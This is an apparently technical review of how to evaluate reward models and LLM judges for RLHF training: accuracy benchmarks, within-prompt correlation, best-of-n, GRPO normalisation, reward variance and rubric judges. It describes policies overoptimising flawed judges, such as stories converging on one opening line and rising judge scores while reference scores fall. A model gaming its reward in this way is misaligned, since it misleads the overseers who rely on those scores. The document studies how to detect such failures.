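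*PoEM* (2026) compares reward models by variance within prompts. It predicts the policy that a new reward would produce by combining policies already trained on other rewards. Five smaller reward models from the same family as a large one together explained 87% of the within-prompt variance in its scores, while nine reward models from other groups explained 55%. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combination of policies from the first set was closer to the policy trained on the large reward model than a second policy trained on that same model was. *PoEM* attributes the difference between the two sets' predictions to the difference in explained variance. With only two sets, this is suggestive evidence that reward models that are close within prompts also produce similar policies.

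Some training methods ignore the scale within each prompt as well. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting a baseline for each prompt leaves the average update unchanged, as *MMR1* (2025) notes for a simpler method, but the division changes it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes a bonus that doubled the reward for every correct answer in some groups. The division removed the bonus's effect on training, apart from a slight difference due to a tiny constant in the denominator. For GRPO, we should therefore also divide by each prompt's standard deviation before comparing two rewards. We shouldn't do this for methods without the division, because it would hide differences that affect the policy.

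### Measuring the loss itself

Best-of-n tests and full training runs measure how well an optimiser does on the true objective. Each result describes one optimiser at one strength, so it is not a distance between the learned objective and the true one.

| Test | What it ignores | Distribution | What a good result can bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Margins | The benchmark's pairs | Best-of-n loss for small n, if the pairs come from the same model |
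| Correlation within prompts | Scale | The rated answers | Loss for a limited chi-squared |
| Best-of-n | Answers too rare to appear in n draws | One model's answers, tilted towards high scores | Loss at that n |
| Full training run | Answers the trained policy doesn't give | The trained policy's answers | Loss for that policy |

### Do benchmark scores predict results after optimisation?

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with human votes. An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the answers. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one and trained a copy of the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models,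 then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

Accuracy on pairs judged by people predicted the votes best, and the benchmark's correlation with the votes was 0.77. Giving more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst raised the correlation to 0.80. Scores on RewardBench, the older standard benchmark, were negatively correlated with the votes.

Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank 20 language models by the average score of their answers, and compared these rankings with people's. The level of agreement had almost no correlation with the later votes. Our restaurant example helps to explain this. Only averages mattered there, because the customer could choose a restaurant but not an evening. Training does the opposite, selecting among one model's answers without being able to switch to another model.

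Nine reward models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A rough 95% interval around 0.77 runs from 0.2 to 0.95, and it doesn't account for the measure having been selected as the best of many. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) avoids this selection problem by fixing its choice of predictor before a blind test. Four of the nine trained models also ended within four points of each other, with uncertainties of about ten points each. Finally, DPO here used a fixed set of answers, so the models could not search for new answers that a reward model overrates.

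Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n and training separately. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following, their benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. The researchers then trained policies on 17 of the reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Low benchmark scores predicted poor policies, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones.

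Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models had started from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

*RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics. But best-of-n performance can be a poor predictor of how well a reward model works in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed similarly in best-of-n, yet two of them quickly degraded the policy under PPO. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks for reward models that follow individual users' tastes, and even the best benchmark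 had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

Best-of-16 sampling can shift the distribution of answers by a chi-squared divergence of at most 7.3, so its answers stay close to those on which the reward model's accuracy was measured. Training against the reward model has no built-in limit on this shift.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

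Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give another reason why accuracy can fail to predict training results. They prove that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as (reward variance)^(−1/3), where reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the current policy's answers to a prompt. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the lower bound on that time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is.

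The softmax policies from earlier show what is going on. When β is small, moving from the reference distribution to V's softmax policy gives

true gain ≈ β · ρ · σ_U · σ_V,

where ρ is the correlation between U and V for that prompt, and σ_U and σ_V are their standard deviations under the reference. Better ordering tends to raise ρ. But if V gives nearly the same score to every answer that the policy is likely to produce, σ_V is small and so is the gain.

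For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly. Training with a model that orders almost every pair of answers wrongly can improve it quickly, because that model gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others. They also prove that the initial policy can determine which of two reward models produces faster improvement. A benchmark that ranks reward models without regard to the policy can't reflect this dependence.

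In the main experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward, and the policy being trained had 2.8 billion parameters. Five learned reward models ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, with reward variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers built a sixth reward by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. Training on this reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did.

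After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, which fits the formula, since it multiplies ρ by σ_V. The negative correlation for accuracy depends heavily on the rewards the researchers chose, and they note that it needn't hold for others. The results also concern how quickly the true reward rises early in training. With longer training, it levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall.

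GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes σ_V from the formula, so a policy should learn as well from a uniformly compressed reward as from the original, except when scores tie. If a judge passes 95% of a policy's answers, then 66% of groups of eight get identical scores, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

### Judges and rubrics

Many developers now use another language model as the reward model. This judge reads two answers and writes a verdict, or it checks one answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that prompt. In 2026, researchers tested whether better judges train better policies, and their results conflict.

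Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges in *R-Align* whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with the first judge kept improving, while a policy trained with the second collapsed. The second judge often picked the right answer for a wrong reason, such as praising bullet points in a reply whose merit was sympathy. On one benchmark this happened in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the first judge.

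They then used another language model to compare each judge's reasons with references, and scored the judges on how often both the verdict and the reason were right. This score had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy on verdicts alone. The gap depends heavily on one judge, whose policy collapsed. Without it, the published scores of the other six judges give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Checking reasons therefore seems most useful for spotting the occasional disastrous judge, which is an especially valuable use of a test.

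Raychev and colleagues compared creative-writing judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with the other judges were better in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average gap between the policies' best ratings was 126 Elo points, which means the higher-rated policy would win about 67% of direct comparisons. Accuracy also predicted policy quality poorly within a single training run. A reasoning judge saved when it was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than the final version, which was 82.3% accurate.

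The "truth" in this study was a larger judge from the same model family that also answered immediately. When a different model compared the best outputs in two of the settings, the immediate judges' policies won 42 of 80 comparisons, although the ratings imply about 60 wins. Part of the measured advantage may therefore reflect a preference the judges share. In one of these settings, 94% of the highly rated stories began with the same line.

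Large differences in accuracy did matter. Fine-tuning a judge on preference data made it much more accurate, and for a judge that answered immediately, fine-tuning also raised the policy's best rating from 476 to 961.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same policy separately with each of five judges. Four were probes, simple classifiers that read the verdict from a language model's internal activations. The fifth wrote its verdicts. The table's middle column gives each judge's agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts, where 1 is perfect. The last column gives GPT-4o's score for the policy after training, compared with 0.232 before training.

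| Judge | Agreement | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the judge that had the highest agreement produced the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many answers scores near the maximum, so scores varied little within each GRPO group. If so, this is a practical example of the tie problem, though the study covers only one policy model and one set of rubrics.

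Two other studies found that better rubrics give better policies. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports that the method with the best rubrics also trained the best policies, and *RubricArmor* (2026) came first on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. Both studies changed the criteria, while Xie and colleagues changed the judge that applied them, so the findings are compatible. In *Rubrics on Trial*, however, the judge used in training and the one that graded the results were both versions of GPT-4.1, so a shared bias would count as improvement.

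The evidence on reasoning judges conflicts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), small judges that didn't reason gave higher and higher scores to the policies trained with them, while a much larger reference judge's scores for the same policies fell very low. With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and fell less. This study and that of Raychev and colleagues used different reference judges, tasks and training methods, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result. I would not choose one judge over another because it reasons or because it is a few points more accurate.

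### A procedure for each use

In the table, T marks advice that rests on a theorem, E advice that rests on experiments, and N advice that rests on neither.

| Use | Measure | Answers to sample | Check that would expose failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking data | Pairwise errors within prompts, weighted by what they lose (T); plain accuracy (E) | The data to be ranked (T) | Accuracy on the worst kind of prompt (E) |
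| Best-of-n | Size of the error within prompts (T); accuracy (E) | The model that will write the answers (T) | People grade the picks at the planned n and well above it (T, E) |
| Training with a penalty | Correlation within prompts for chi-squared, exponential moments for KL (T) | The reference policy (T) and a short trial run (N) | Growth in the gap between the training judge and a second judge (T, E) |
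| Training without a penalty | Spread of scores within prompts (T, E); results of a full run (E) | The policy to be trained, before and after training (T, E) | People compare early and late answers without knowing which is which (N) |

When a reward model is used only to rank data by choosing the better of two existing answers, its average loss per pair equals the share of pairs it gets wrong times the average true margin on those pairs. People can supply rough margins by saying whether an answer is slightly or much better. If they don't, the error rate times the range of the true objective still gives an upper bound on the loss. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, which used reward models in much this way, accuracy was the best predictor.

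Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n sampling. If the reward model is imperfect, Huang and colleagues' results on mean squared error and coverage apply, and the reward model must be more precise as n grows.

Human labels are most useful on the answers that the reward model picks. In the four-outcome example, people would need to grade about 3,000 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing outcome 4. If they grade the winners of best-of-16 instead, they need about 190, and with best-of-1,000 they need three. The reward model still has to score about 3,000 answers in each case, but that is much cheaper than having people grade them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, likewise stresses reliability in the regions that optimisation will reach. Testing above the planned n shows whether the true score will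 soon start to fall, as it did for many reward models on the coding problems of Frick and colleagues.

To evaluate a reward model for training with a penalty, we first subtract each prompt's average, then compute the correlation with human scores on the reference policy's answers. With this correlation and the chi-squared shift, we can use the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues to calculate how much gain is guaranteed, if any. Noisy ratings weaken the guarantee but don't invalidate it. If half the variance in the ratings is noise, even a perfect reward model has a correlation of only 0.71, so it helps to collect several ratings per answer. For a KL penalty, we need the exponential moments of the reward model's error, which a sample can badly underestimate if it misses a rare, overrated answer.

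During training, the change in the average error matters more than its level. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies this idea by scoring the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge doesn't affect the trend in the gap between their scores, so a widening gap is a warning. However, the second judge can also overrate bad answers, and no theorem or experiment establishes how wide a gap is safe.

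A stronger penalty isn't always better. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths, and the weakest led to the highest ratings from their reference judge.

Some recent work with rubrics, including *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), uses no KL penalty by default. Without this penalty, the theorems require a limit on the error's range, which no sample can establish. A reward between 0 and 1 limits the size of the error, but that limit is not small compared with the true reward's range.

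Before training, it is worth checking how much the scores vary among the actual policy's answers to each prompt, and how many groups of answers would tie. The only direct evidence comes from a full run with the same base model, prompts and algorithm, lasting at least as long as the planned training. People should then compare answers from early and late in the run and look for patterns a judge might miss, such as a repeated opening line. If the policy or the length of training changes, we have to repeat the test, because no study yet shows how far one run's result carries over to another.
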